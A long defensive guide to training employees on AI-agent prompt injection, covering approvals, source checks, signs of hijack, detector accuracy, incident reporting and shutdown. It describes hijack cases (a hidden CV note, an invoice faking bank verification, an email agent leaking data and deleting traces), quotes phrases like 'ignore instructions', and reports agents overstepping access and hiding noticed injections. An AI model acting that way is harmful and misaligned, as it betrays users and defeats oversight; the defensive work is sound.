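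The other question is who is in charge. The UK's NCSC, one of the six, published its own summary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before putting an agent into service who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. A staff course would do better to open with the names and phone numbers of the people in these roles than with a definition of machine learning.

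The NCSC issued interim recommendations on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace these recommendations. Ireland's cyber security centre (NCSC-IE) surveyed public bodies for its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), and training frameworks were among the kinds of support they valued most.

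The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre goes a little further than the six agencies and sorts its advice into people, process and technology. Under "people", it advises staff to keep sensitive information out of their prompts, treat an assistant's output as untrusted, and recognise suspicious phrases such as "ignore instructions" or "enter debug mode". The first two are useful, but recognising suspicious phrases will seldom help, because employees usually can't see planted text and the more dangerous kind reads like ordinary business email. The centre lists more measures under "process" and "technology", which seems the right proportion.

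### Before the task: access and instructions

Before handing over a task, an employee should know what the agent can read and what it can do. Anthropic teaches this as a distinction between read tools, which open an inbox or look at the screen, and write tools, which send, change or delete things. It takes a minute to explain and gives employees a rough idea of how bad a hijack could be. A hijacked agent that can only read may mislead its user, and one that can also send messages may give away data as well.

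Whoever provides an agent should write down, in two or three lines, what it can reach, because employees can't reasonably be expected to work this out for themselves. Cowork, for example, can access local files only in the folders its user has connected, except when it operates the screen. It can then change files elsewhere through any app the user has approved. Its limits on internet access also do not cover its web search tool.

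The next rule is to disconnect any tools and data the agent doesn't need for the task. A folder with copies of the relevant files is safer than access to a whole drive. This is least privilege again, applied by the employee, and it covers cases that a central setting can't foresee, because only the employee knows what the day's task requires. But some agents need lasting access, such as one that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning. And someone who has to reconnect the same tools four times a day will soon tire of it and leave them connected. Where possible, the software should grant access for one task and then withdraw it.

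Employees should also give narrow instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because a broad request makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent. A request such as "List the invoices that arrived this week and give the amount of each" reduces that risk. It also makes it easier for the employee to notice later if the agent did something unrelated to listing invoices.

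A narrow instruction does not protect against a determined attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian hijacked an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Narrow instructions are probably more useful for preventing agents from overstepping when there is no attacker, especially if the instructions require approval before the agent contacts outsiders.

### During the task: approval prompts

When an approval prompt appears, the employee should check who will receive something, what data will go to them, and whether anyone can undo the action, because these determine how much damage a mistake would do. An employee can move a misfiled draft in a minute but can't take back a customer list sent to the wrong address. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* has a similar checklist of app, account and proposed action. The account is also worth checking for anyone who uses the same agent with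 a personal mailbox and a shared one.

The employee should then ask whether the action follows from the task. If the task was to summarise a contract and the agent wants to email someone, the employee should refuse and stop the task, even if the message looks harmless. This is easier than judging whether an attack is under way, because the employee only has to remember what they asked for and doesn't need to know about prompt injection. Employees will sometimes refuse an action that would have been helpful, and training should tell them in advance that nobody will mind.

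An attack can pass this test by hiding behind an action the user expects, such as sending the auditor a file in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The employee can then defend against it only by opening the file, or by refusing the action if they can't open it. Staff will do this for a handful of prompts a day but not for a hundred. Anthropic similarly tells Cowork users not to expect to validate every command, and to watch instead for a task that goes beyond what they asked. The number of prompts is configurable, and if it is too high, more training in reading them will achieve little.

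### After the task: checking the original

Employees should check important results against the original source. If an agent reports that a supplier has changed its payment terms, the employee should open the supplier's letter. Asking the agent whether it is sure is not enough, because any planted text may still be in the conversation and could influence the second answer too.

An agent's manner is also not a reliable guide to whether its work is correct. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents can sound confident and warm without matching competence, and that people may rely on errors because they are stated confidently. The paper also describes how selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every stated fact is true. For example, a summary of an inbox can be accurate in every sentence but leave out the one email that mattered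 to the decision.

This rule is weakest against omissions, because checking each item in a summary against its source will not reveal an item that was left out. To catch omissions from an inbox summary, the employee has to look through the inbox from time to time, including messages already marked as read. If the agent can delete messages, even that may fail, and the remaining evidence will be in a log. The six agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs, which requires a technical control.

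Checking also uses up some of the time the agent saved, so people limit their checking and tend to check what is easy. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues trusted the AI with the logic and looked only for "simple syntax errors". The employer therefore needs to define "important". It might require employees to check the source whenever a result affects a payment, a contract, or someone's job or health, and leave other checks to their discretion.

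### Procedures or a questioning habit of mind

All these rules tell people what to do at a particular moment. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who also teaches at the SANS Institute, a training organisation, argues in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that training should consist of such rules and stop encouraging general suspicion. He says earlier awareness programmes went wrong by telling people to distrust links and attachments that they had to open to do their jobs, instead of explaining a process, such as how to report something odd. He expects employers to repeat the mistake by adding "be careful with AI" to the curriculum.

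Zeltser thinks advice to be sceptical will work even less well for AI tools than for phishing. A phishing email comes from a stranger, but an AI tool helps the employee every day and was chosen by the employer. He cites a survey in which 66% of respondents relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Nobody can stay sceptical of a tool they use all day, and he adds that even people who know a lot about AI can be influenced by it. So employees should learn to contact the security team, rather than argue with the tool, when it recommends something outside normal limits or suggests getting round a process.

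Only this part of his answer is training. He also wants confirmation steps that an agent cannot bypass for payments, permission changes and data exports, much as companies already require two people to approve a wire transfer. He wants organisations to include AI in their security exercises and to keep records of what the agent suggested. When an employee follows an agent's bad advice, the finance system logs a legitimate action by a human, and investigators may blame the employee for a decision that an attacker steered. Staff who expect such blame have a reason to keep quiet, so the missing record is a problem for training too.

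Li and colleagues, who ran the HAT-Lab experiment, conclude instead that training should change how people think when they delegate a task. They say that a person who receives a suspicious email asks "Is this safe?", while a person who has delegated a task thinks like a manager waiting for a result and asks "Is this done?" They consider rules on their own too shallow, and want training to let people experience a harmless hijack so that they develop a lasting habit of questioning what the agent does.

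Both sides have weaknesses. Zeltser argues from professional experience and reports no trial. His procedure also begins only when an employee notices something abnormal, and many hijacks produce results that look normal, such as a fare that is $10 too high. The HAT-Lab evidence for a questioning habit is not much firmer, since it rests mostly on how people described themselves after the tasks. Li and colleagues treat the failure of their one-time notice as a sign that simply telling people to be careful is useless, but most participants did not confirm seeing the notice, so it was hardly a fair test of teaching.

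The two approaches agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both reject "be careful" as an instruction, attribute the problem to the trust that staff develop in a useful tool, and recommend that staff practise on simulated incidents. They can also be combined by tying the question to an event that happens whether or not anyone is suspicious. The procedure "Before I reject an applicant, I open the CV" serves the same purpose as a questioning habit, and an employee can follow it even when the agent has been right forty times in a row that day. No one has yet tested whether such fixed checks catch more hijacks than general scepticism, but they at least do not depend on a state of mind that people find hard to keep up.

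### What developers tell their own users

Many employers will be tempted to pass on the safety advice of the companies that sell agents unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users to limit what the agent can reach, give it specific instructions and review consequential actions before approving them. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* adds a useful step, in which the agent shows a plan before it starts and the user checks whether it has interpreted the request, the page and any personal information correctly. The plan can't reveal an attack that the agent will meet on a later page, but the user can compare the agent's actions with it.

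OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much monitoring they expect from users. OpenAI's current tips concentrate on settings, instructions and confirmations, and the company admits that they may not prevent every attack. Anthropic asks more of its users. Since Cowork came out in January, it has advised them to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Simon Willison, a software developer who has written a great deal about prompt injection, objected at once in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026) that it was unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers. His objection is strong, given how few HAT-Lab participants noticed anything. Anthropic's page now also describes specific things to look for, such as access to files the user never mentioned, which is fairer to the user but still depends on someone watching.

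Anthropic gives more practical advice for scheduled tasks, which run while the user is away. It recommends starting with simple summaries, keeping such tasks away from sensitive files, purchases and outgoing messages, and reviewing the results after each run. This advice limits what the agent does instead of relying on the user to watch it work, and an employer could enforce the same limits through a setting.

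Some vendor advice is stricter than the way people use the products. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly discourages using the company's browser agent for legal documents, for work accounts with sensitive company data, or on sites that contain other people's personal information. These uses make up a good part of office work in a browser. An employer that hands out this list without comment invites staff to ignore all of it, including the parts that matter. The employer should decide which of these uses to permit, put controls around those, and forbid the rest.

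It would also be a mistake for employers to copy Anthropic's rule that users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. That rule may be reasonable between a company and its customer, but an employee usually did not choose the agent, set its permissions or decide how often it requests approval. DIGIT reports that the UK's NCSC wants a named person to answer for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives, and that person will seldom be the user.

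The advice also goes out of date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* still lists sensible rules, including one against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything", under a notice that the product no longer exists. A course built on screenshots of that product would now be obsolete. Dartmouth College's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* takes a better approach, explaining the risk to staff in terms of what Claude can see and what it is allowed to do. That explanation will still apply if the menus change, or even if the college switches suppliers.

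Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites any test of whether users who follow this advice suffer fewer hijacks. Most of the advice rests instead on sound reasoning about how the attacks work.

### Who needs to know what

Employees who only occasionally ask an agent for a summary or a travel plan need very little training. They should know which agent they may use, what it should not have access to, and whom to contact. They should also know to check important results at the source. They would forget more detailed training by the next time they used the tool.

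People who delegate an inbox, recruitment or payments to an agent need more training, because their agents constantly read material from strangers and have access that an attacker would want. The employer should work through their actual jobs and settle which messages the agent may answer and which it may only draft replies to, who sees the applications it rejects, and what happens when an email announces new bank details for a supplier. The email and the agent should never be relied on to confirm such a change. Someone should call the supplier on a number already in the company's records, as a careful finance department would have done before it had agents.

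Connecting a new tool to an agent is riskier than it looks. In the HAT-Lab travel task, the instruction to inflate a competitor's fare was in the description of a ride-booking tool, which the agent read to learn how to use the tool but which users don't normally see. Anthropic and OpenAI both connect tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Anthropic warns Cowork users that some of these add-ons run on their computer with the same permissions as any other program. The best training for most employees is therefore a single rule, to ask before connecting anything. Software can enforce this rule. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, only owners and administrators of a business workspace can add custom connections, so that ordinary users don't add unvetted ones by accident.

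The few people allowed to add tools should be taught to check who made a tool and what permissions it requests, to read its description for anything that looks like a command or a sales pitch, and to test it in isolation before using it with real data. They should also keep a list of the tools they have connected, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends, so that they can disconnect any that are compromised.

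Approvers, such as a finance manager releasing a payment, confirm actions that someone else's agent has prepared. They did not give the agent its task, so they can't check the request from memory. They need to see the original instruction and the underlying document, with enough time to read both. Above all, they need to know that refusing is part of the job. If a manager complains every time a payment is late, approvers will learn not to refuse, whatever the course taught them. The six agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An organisation that does this can send approvers only the few requests that need a careful reading.

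### A recruiter and a hidden note

Suppose a recruiter wants an agent to shortlist five of 60 applicants for an analyst job, and one applicant has put a note in an invisible layer of their PDF CV. Li and colleagues built such a CV for HAT-Lab. Its note credited the candidate with a "superior education background", which was not among the job's criteria, and "extensive experience in mathematics", which the job description did ask for.

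The employer has already limited the agent's access. The agent can open one folder, which holds the applications for this job, and can write one document. It has no access to email, salaries or the records of other applicants. The employer could also have the software turn each CV into an image and read the text from that, so that the agent gets only what a person would see. This is a form of the input cleaning that the six agencies recommend. It would remove an invisible layer of text, though tiny grey type might survive. In this example, the employer has not taken this extra step.

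The recruiter gives the agent a narrow instruction to score each CV against the five criteria in the advertisement and quote the words that support each score. The quotations make the results much quicker to check. But the agent reads the doctored CV, follows the note in it and puts that applicant first. The ranking is wrong even though every technical control has worked. No approval prompt appears, because ranking applicants is the agent's job.

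If the recruiter asks the agent whether the top candidate is really that good, the agent will probably repeat the claim, perhaps more strongly, because the note is still in its context. The recruiter instead follows the department's rule and opens all five shortlisted CVs. The agent quoted "extensive experience in mathematics", but those words are not visible on the top candidate's CV. The recruiter should check by eye, because a text search may find the invisible words and seem to confirm the quote.

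This check works well because the applicant wanted to be shortlisted, and the recruiter reads the shortlist. A note telling the agent to mark down everyone else would be harder to catch. If the recruiter also read five of the 55 rejected CVs at random, the chance of reading any particular victim's CV would be only one in eleven. The chance of finding at least one victim is higher when there are many, but an employer that must be able to defend every rejection can't leave the rejections to the agent.

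The same note might have told the agent to send the other applicants' details to an outside address. The agent could not have done so because email was not connected. If the recruiter had left it connected, the agent might have asked for permission to send a file, and the recruiter should have refused, because scoring CVs doesn't require sending messages. Either way, the recruiter should report the CV and not just reject the applicant, since the file is still in the folder and the next agent to open it will read the same note.

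## Signs of unusual agent behaviour

An employee sees an agent's messages, its approval prompts and its finished work. Few employees will read the records of everything the agent opened, searched, sent or deleted. Training for ordinary staff should therefore cover what they can see, while specialists and software monitor the records.

### What an employee can see

Anthropic tells users of its browser agent to stop the task if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. The signs below are more typical of work with email and documents. Each can have an innocent explanation, and staff who don't know that may raise so many false alarms that they stop reporting.

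| Sign | Innocent explanation | Quick way to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The plan changes after the agent reads a document | The document contains relevant news, such as a new deadline | Open the document and look for a reason a colleague would accept |
| The agent asks for access the task doesn't need | It is taking an odd route, or the software bundles several permissions together | Refuse, and see whether the agent can finish without it |
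| A message or file is going to an unknown recipient | The supplier has a new member of staff | Look the address up in the company's own records, not in the email the agent read |
| Items are missing or altered | The agent couldn't open a file, or misread a figure | Count the items and compare the doubtful one with the original |
| The agent advises skipping a normal check | The check doesn't apply, for example because the sum is too small | Ask the person responsible for the check |

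None of these checks relies on the agent's own explanation, which planted text could influence. Employees can use them to see whether there is an ordinary reason for what happened, though the checks don't establish the cause. If there is no ordinary reason, the employee should stop the task and report what happened.

An agent can behave alarmingly even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two such cases and mentions no attacker in either. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, it was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An employee who stopped the agent and reported it would still have done the right thing.

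Missing or altered items are the hardest sign to interpret. Accidental errors tend to be haphazard, while an attacker wants a particular result, so it helps to ask who would benefit from the error. Employees have reason to be suspicious if the only email missing from a summary is a warning about a deadline, or if the only wrong price favours a particular supplier. This doesn't prove an attack, because any omission that causes trouble will look deliberate afterwards.

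An agent's advice to skip a check is the easiest sign to teach, because employees need no technical knowledge to recognise it. Zeltser also proposes it as one of the triggers for contacting security.

People also seem more willing to question a plan than a single action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably not what the user wanted. Still, users are more likely to notice a change if the agent shows a revised plan before continuing than if it asks about each step separately.

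### Hijacks that show no signs

A successful hijack may show none of these signs, because the agent can do exactly what the employee asked while also carrying out the attacker's instructions. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a browser agent running on a small Google model, in a test environment with files, messages and invented private data. In 194 cases the attack made the agent change something in that environment, and in 182 of them (94%) the agent also completed the user's task.

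In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack generally counted only if the agent's final message concealed it, and attackers still succeeded thousands of times. Most HAT-Lab participants also missed the hijacks they were shown. A course that teaches a list of signs should therefore also teach that an agent can be hijacked without showing any of them. Otherwise staff may assume that an agent showing no signs is safe, and stop checking important results against the source.

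### What only the records show

The hijacked email agent in HAT-Lab left the inbox looking clean, but Li and colleagues' platform also logged the conversation, the agent's reasoning and its calls to other software. An investigator with those logs could have seen the agent read a message, collect personal details from other emails, send them out and delete the evidence. Each step could be routine for an email agent, so an investigator would need to see the whole sequence to recognise the attack.

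The May 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends monitoring everything an agent does, including its memory use and internal reasoning, not just its inputs and outputs. Five kinds of record matter most for a hijack.

- **Tool calls.** The log should show each action with its time and details, so that an investigator can see what was sent or deleted, and in what order.
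- **Sources read.** The agencies want logs to record which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved. Without this, nobody can find the planted text.
- **Data leaving.** The guide recommends software that blocks or flags outgoing confidential data and is tuned to how agents behave. An agent can send more in a minute than an employee would in a week.
- **Changes of permission.** The agencies advise logging these and auditing them regularly. An agent that gains access to the payroll folder on a Tuesday afternoon should have a request from somebody to explain it.
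- **Gaps between stated intention and action.** If the agent reports that it summarised the inbox and the log also contains two deletions, software can flag the mismatch. The guide suggests several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with the system's logs.

The agencies acknowledge that unusual agent behaviour is difficult to detect. Agents produce huge logs, and much of the content is repetitive and loosely structured. Some tools operate outside the organisation's monitoring, and an agent may hand work to other agents that nobody is watching. Software that learns what is normal can also miss an attacker who works through a trusted agent, because the agent's identity is legitimate.

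The guide doesn't rank its monitoring recommendations or set alert thresholds. A small employer could reasonably start by monitoring outgoing messages, deletions, file sharing and permission changes, because these do the most damage and are rare enough to review. Before buying an agent, the employer should ask whether customers can get these records and how long the supplier keeps them.

### When the agent advises and the employee acts

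Even good monitoring can miss a hijack in which the employee takes the final step. Suppose planted text in an invoice leads an agent to tell a finance clerk that it has verified a supplier's new bank details. The clerk enters them and pays. The payment system records a normal payment by an authorised person. The agent's log, if there is one, shows that it read an invoice and answered a question. Neither record looks suspicious, and the two are not usually linked.

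Zeltser calls this the audit trail gap. He notes that older kinds of fraud leave a record, such as a phishing email in the inbox or a fraudulent call in the phone records, but most companies do not link an AI tool's advice to the action that followed, if they record the advice at all. He cites OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, whose similar warning describes the agent as an untraceable influence on the person who performs the recorded action.

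The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, separate from any user's. This lets an investigator tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Separate identities don't help in the clerk's case, because the clerk did make the payment.

Zeltser thinks engineers should close the gap by storing the agent's suggestions and linking them to the resulting transactions. Until then, an employer can keep agent conversations for a fixed period and ask staff to mark payments and permission changes that an agent recommended. It should also tell staff who may read the conversations and why. Employees who suspect that the records exist to monitor them will be tempted to move their questions to a private account, where the employer can't investigate them.

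### How well automatic detectors work

Some detectors scan incoming content for planted instructions. Chen and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity and two universities built 38,675 pairs of web pages to train and test such detectors. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 pairs and used the other 9,175 to compare it with 16 existing models.

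The table gives results for pages in HTML, the code used to write web pages. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates in the paper.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 67% |
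| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

The share of attacks a model catches means little without the share of clean pages it wrongly flags. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged two-thirds of the clean pages. Llama 3.1 8B rarely flagged any page, so it raised few false alarms.

BrowseSafe-Guard did best, but it was trained on pages from the same collection. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean pages in Markdown, a simplified text format. The collection also favours obvious attacks. The researchers included a suspected injection from a live website only if at least four of six votes from three AI models confirmed it, and they class 96% of all injections as explicit. Meta's detectors did about as well as chance on the plausible business emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote, so these high scores may not carry over to a careful attacker's email.

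A persistent attacker can also get past the detector. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of the small Google model and let an attacking system revise each injection up to 64 times. Attacks succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. The detector also blocked some harmless pages, which reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 98% to 91%.

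Other detectors ignore the content the agent reads and check whether its next action fits the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which a hijacked agent could otherwise use to get an action approved, or the web pages and files where text could be planted.

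In Anthropic's tests, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved.

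In a later comparison, people stopped dangerous commands much less often than the checker did. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped only six commands that the checker allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an employee would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product. But the gap is so large that an employer should not count on human approval to make up for a missing automatic check.

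Content scanning and action checks can work together. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that professionally designed attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 alone and never with both detectors. The company's November 2025 safeguards, which relied on scanning, only reduced the rate for the older Claude Opus 4.5 from 17.6% to 16.7%.

### Asking the agent to flag suspicious content

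An employer can also add one sentence to the agent's standing instructions telling it to warn its user about anything suspicious it reads. OpenAI says it trains its models to ignore prompt injections or flag them to users.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the idea on 4,300 emails containing injections that people had written for a public hacking challenge. They told the agent to summarise the emails and add a security alert if it found suspicious content. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, flagged 89.8% of the injections. A version with extra training to resist prompt injection flagged only 54.6%. Neither version sent any of the messages the attackers wanted. The extra training seems to have taught the model to ignore planted instructions without reporting them. This protects the user from that email but leaves the organisation unaware of the attack.

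The 89.8% figure is encouraging, but it comes from attacks that failed. A hijacked agent may behave differently, since the attacker can tell it to keep quiet. Many of the injections were also crude (one opens with "Hey dude"). The test contained no clean emails, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Newer models differ in whether they tell the user about an injection they have noticed. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of documents designed to plant false entries in an agent's memory, found that Kimi and GPT-5.5 sometimes recognised an injection in their reasoning and then gave the user a normal answer without mentioning it. Claude flagged the attempt openly even with no defence switched on. But when Claude did follow an injection, it complied at once with no sign of deliberation, so the user would get no warning when an attack succeeded.

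While working on a task, a model may even follow an injection that it can recognise in a separate test. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had identified that page as an attack in the classification test. Most of these cases were probably not serious hijacks, because "following" included partial compliance, such as adopting an answer format specified in the planted text.

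The instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, and a warning shows the security team where the planted text is. Staff should report every such warning, even if the agent says it ignored the injection. They should not take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real hijacks are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents carry out 4,000 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 involves a hijack. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of hijacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary tasks. The organisation can run it on every task, or only on the 2% of tasks that send data outside the organisation. The second column assumes that all hijacks occur in those tasks.

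| | Every task | Only tasks that send data outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks checked per day | 4,000 | 80 |
| Hijacks per day | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Real alarms per day | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| False alarms per day | 20 | 0.4 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 557 | 1 in 12 |

If the detector raises alarms on every task, the security team gets 20 a day, and only about one every four weeks is real. Few people would still read the 500th carefully. If the same detector raises alarms only on outgoing data, the team gets one every two or three days and catches just as many hijacks. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common hijacks are in offices. If they were ten times as common as assumed here, about one alarm in 57 would be real with alarms on every task, and nearly one in two with alarms only on outgoing data.

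By the same arithmetic, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see a false alarm about once a month and a real hijack about once in 40 years, so employees can't learn to recognise hijacks from experience.

Real detection systems also raise many false alarms. To build their collection, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million web pages that either a working detector had flagged or a search for suspicious phrases had found. Three AI models rechecked the pages and found that only 5.3% contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. Even if the detector had flagged all of these, at most about one in nine of its alarms would have been correct. Phrase searches alone were more accurate but still produced many errors. Khodayari and colleagues got 27,860 matches in their web archive and confirmed 12,075 of them.

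The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.5% per task is also lower than many products would achieve. Anthropic's 0.4% rate is per action, and a task can involve many actions. If the checker examined 20 actions in a task and its errors were independent, nearly 8% of ordinary tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. Anthropic limits interruptions by sending most blocks back to the agent, which tries another way, and involving a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The blocks should still be logged, because a series of them may be the only trace of a failed attack.

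Alarms limited to outgoing data would miss a hijacked agent that hides a deadline warning or moves a job applicant up a list, because it sends nothing outside. For such tasks, the organisation could have someone check a small random sample of results each week against the agent's log and the original documents. The sample would miss most individual hijacks, but it could reveal a planted instruction that keeps affecting the same kind of work.

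## Reporting a suspected hijack and responding to it

An employee who notices an agent behaving oddly has to act before anyone knows the cause. The first steps are the same for a hijack, an ordinary mistake and an agent that has overstepped its task, because in each case the agent can do more harm while it keeps running. These steps should fit on a card beside the screen. The security team's response takes longer and needs access that ordinary staff don't have.

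### The employee's first steps

1. **Stop the agent.** The employee presses the stop button, refuses any approval prompt that is waiting, and pauses scheduled tasks that use the same agent. Closing the window may not be enough, because some agents carry on in the background. A false alarm costs a few minutes, while an agent can send dozens of messages in the time it takes to ask a colleague's opinion.
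2. **Don't ask it to explain or undo anything.** Planted text could shape the explanation. Asking the agent to undo its work means letting it take more actions with the same access, and it may destroy evidence. The hijacked email agent in HAT-Lab deleted its own traces, so a request to tidy up could finish the attacker's job.
3. **Keep the session and the source content.** The conversation and the suspicious email or file should stay where they are. Forwarding the email puts the planted text in another inbox, where another agent may read it. Pasting it into a second AI tool for an opinion carries the same risk.
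4. **Report it at once, by the one route everybody knows.** The employee doesn't need to be sure, or to have worked out what happened.
5. **Say what the agent had access to.** The security team will decide how urgent the case is largely from this. An agent that could read one folder is a smaller problem than one that could send email from the finance mailbox.

If the agent has made or prompted a payment, the employee should phone finance or the bank as soon as the agent has stopped, before the remaining steps, because a bank can sometimes recall a transfer if it is told quickly enough.

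These steps follow from how prompt injection works, but they have not been tested in a trial. The second step will feel the least natural, because when a helpful assistant does something strange, the obvious response is to ask it why. Training should explain the reason for this rule, or staff will break it when they are curious.

### A short report form

A long form delays reports and discourages people from making them. The form below has seven questions, and employees must answer only the first three before sending it. They can answer "don't know" to the rest. The example concerns a purchasing assistant whose agent tried to set up email forwarding.

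| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Who are you, and how can we reach you now? | Purchasing, extension 214 |
| What did you ask the agent to do? | Summarise this week's supplier emails |
| What did it do, or try to do, that you didn't expect? | Asked to forward all invoices to an address I don't know |
| Have you stopped it? | Yes, at 10:20. I refused the request |
| What had it been reading? (Say where it is. Don't forward it.) | An email about new packaging prices, 9:42 today, still in my inbox |
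| What can it read, and what can it send, change or delete? | My mailbox and the shared purchasing folder. It can send email |
| Has anything gone out, been paid or disappeared? | Not that I can see |

The form has no question about whether the incident was an attack, because most staff would have to guess, and some who guessed "no" would not send it.

### What the security team does next

The team first cuts the agent's access, because the employee may have stopped one conversation but left the agent's connections to other software working. These connections usually depend on tokens, stored keys that let an agent into a mailbox or drive without a password. A token can keep working after the employee changes the password, so the team has to revoke it separately. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists containment, token replacement, access review and communication as the parts of a response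 plan for an agent that "did something it shouldn't". The team should disable the agent's account rather than delete it, because deleting it may also erase the records.

The team should next save the logs, including the conversation, the tool calls, the approvals and the list of sources the agent read. It also needs records kept outside the agent, such as network traffic, which can show data leaving even if this doesn't appear in the agent's transcript. Some suppliers keep logs only for a limited time, so the team should export a copy on the first day and store it where nobody can edit it.

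Once the team has the sources, it can look for the planted text and find out who else received it. It searches mailboxes and shared folders for the same sender, file or wording, removes the copies it finds, and checks the logs of every agent that had already read one. An exact search will miss versions that the attacker reworded for each recipient. The employee may also have blamed the wrong document, which is another reason to work from the log.

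The team should save the evidence before reversing the agent's actions, because reversing them can overwrite it. The team should use the log to list those actions, including changes that will outlast the session, such as forwarding rules, shared links and newly connected tools. An agent with a memory needs particular care because planted text stored there can influence later conversations, as the Isle of Man centre warns, and may survive after the team has deleted the original email. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending out a customer list, but the team can still warn the customers and ask the recipient to delete it.

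The team should also tell the agent's supplier, which may hold records the employer can't see and may be able to protect other customers from the same planted text. A useful report includes the time, the product and model, the planted text and the actions that followed, with the employer's confidential data removed. If the agent sent something false or harmful to an outsider, the outsider needs to know too.

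The last step is to reply to the employee who reported the problem, and there is some evidence that replies encourage further reports. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment at a large company where about 21,000 employees had a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. Some got a reply to every report, while others got one only when they had reported a legitimate email by mistake. Employees who had received a reply confirming a correct report went on to report more emails than the rest.

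The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Employees counted as having received a confirmation only if they had reported at least one malicious or simulated email, which frequent reporters are more likely to have done. Employees who were eligible for confirmations but had reported only legitimate emails went into the other group, which would lower its average even if the replies had no effect. But a reply takes a minute, and an employee who hears nothing may reasonably conclude that nobody read the report. The team should reply the same day with what it found, even if it found nothing wrong.

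### How to shut an agent down

According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt autonomous agents immediately. The NCSC adds that this may take more than stopping the AI process. It also wants controls that rapidly restrict the agent's network access and break its connection to the computers that run the underlying model.

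Ending an agent's process stops the copy that somebody has noticed, but another copy may be running elsewhere. Disconnecting the agent from the network keeps it from sending anything out, but it may still be able to change local files. Cutting off its access to the model keeps it from choosing a next step, but an action it has already started may finish.

The NCSC wrote mainly for organisations that build their own environments for agents. An employer that buys a finished product controls less of the system, but its administrator can still do something similar by switching the product off for one user or for everybody, revoking the product's tokens in the email and file systems, and blocking its web address on the company network. All three are worth setting up, because only the first depends on the supplier's control panel.

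Deciding who may order a shutdown is harder, and the NCSC wants organisations to do so before an agent goes into service. If the person on duty has to find a director first, the agent keeps running in the meantime. An employer could let anyone on the help desk stop a single user's agent, let the security lead on duty stop every agent that reads a particular mailbox or folder, and reserve a complete shutdown for a named manager and a deputy. People hesitate to use a power if they might have to justify it afterwards, so the rule should state that an unnecessary shutdown made in good faith is acceptable.

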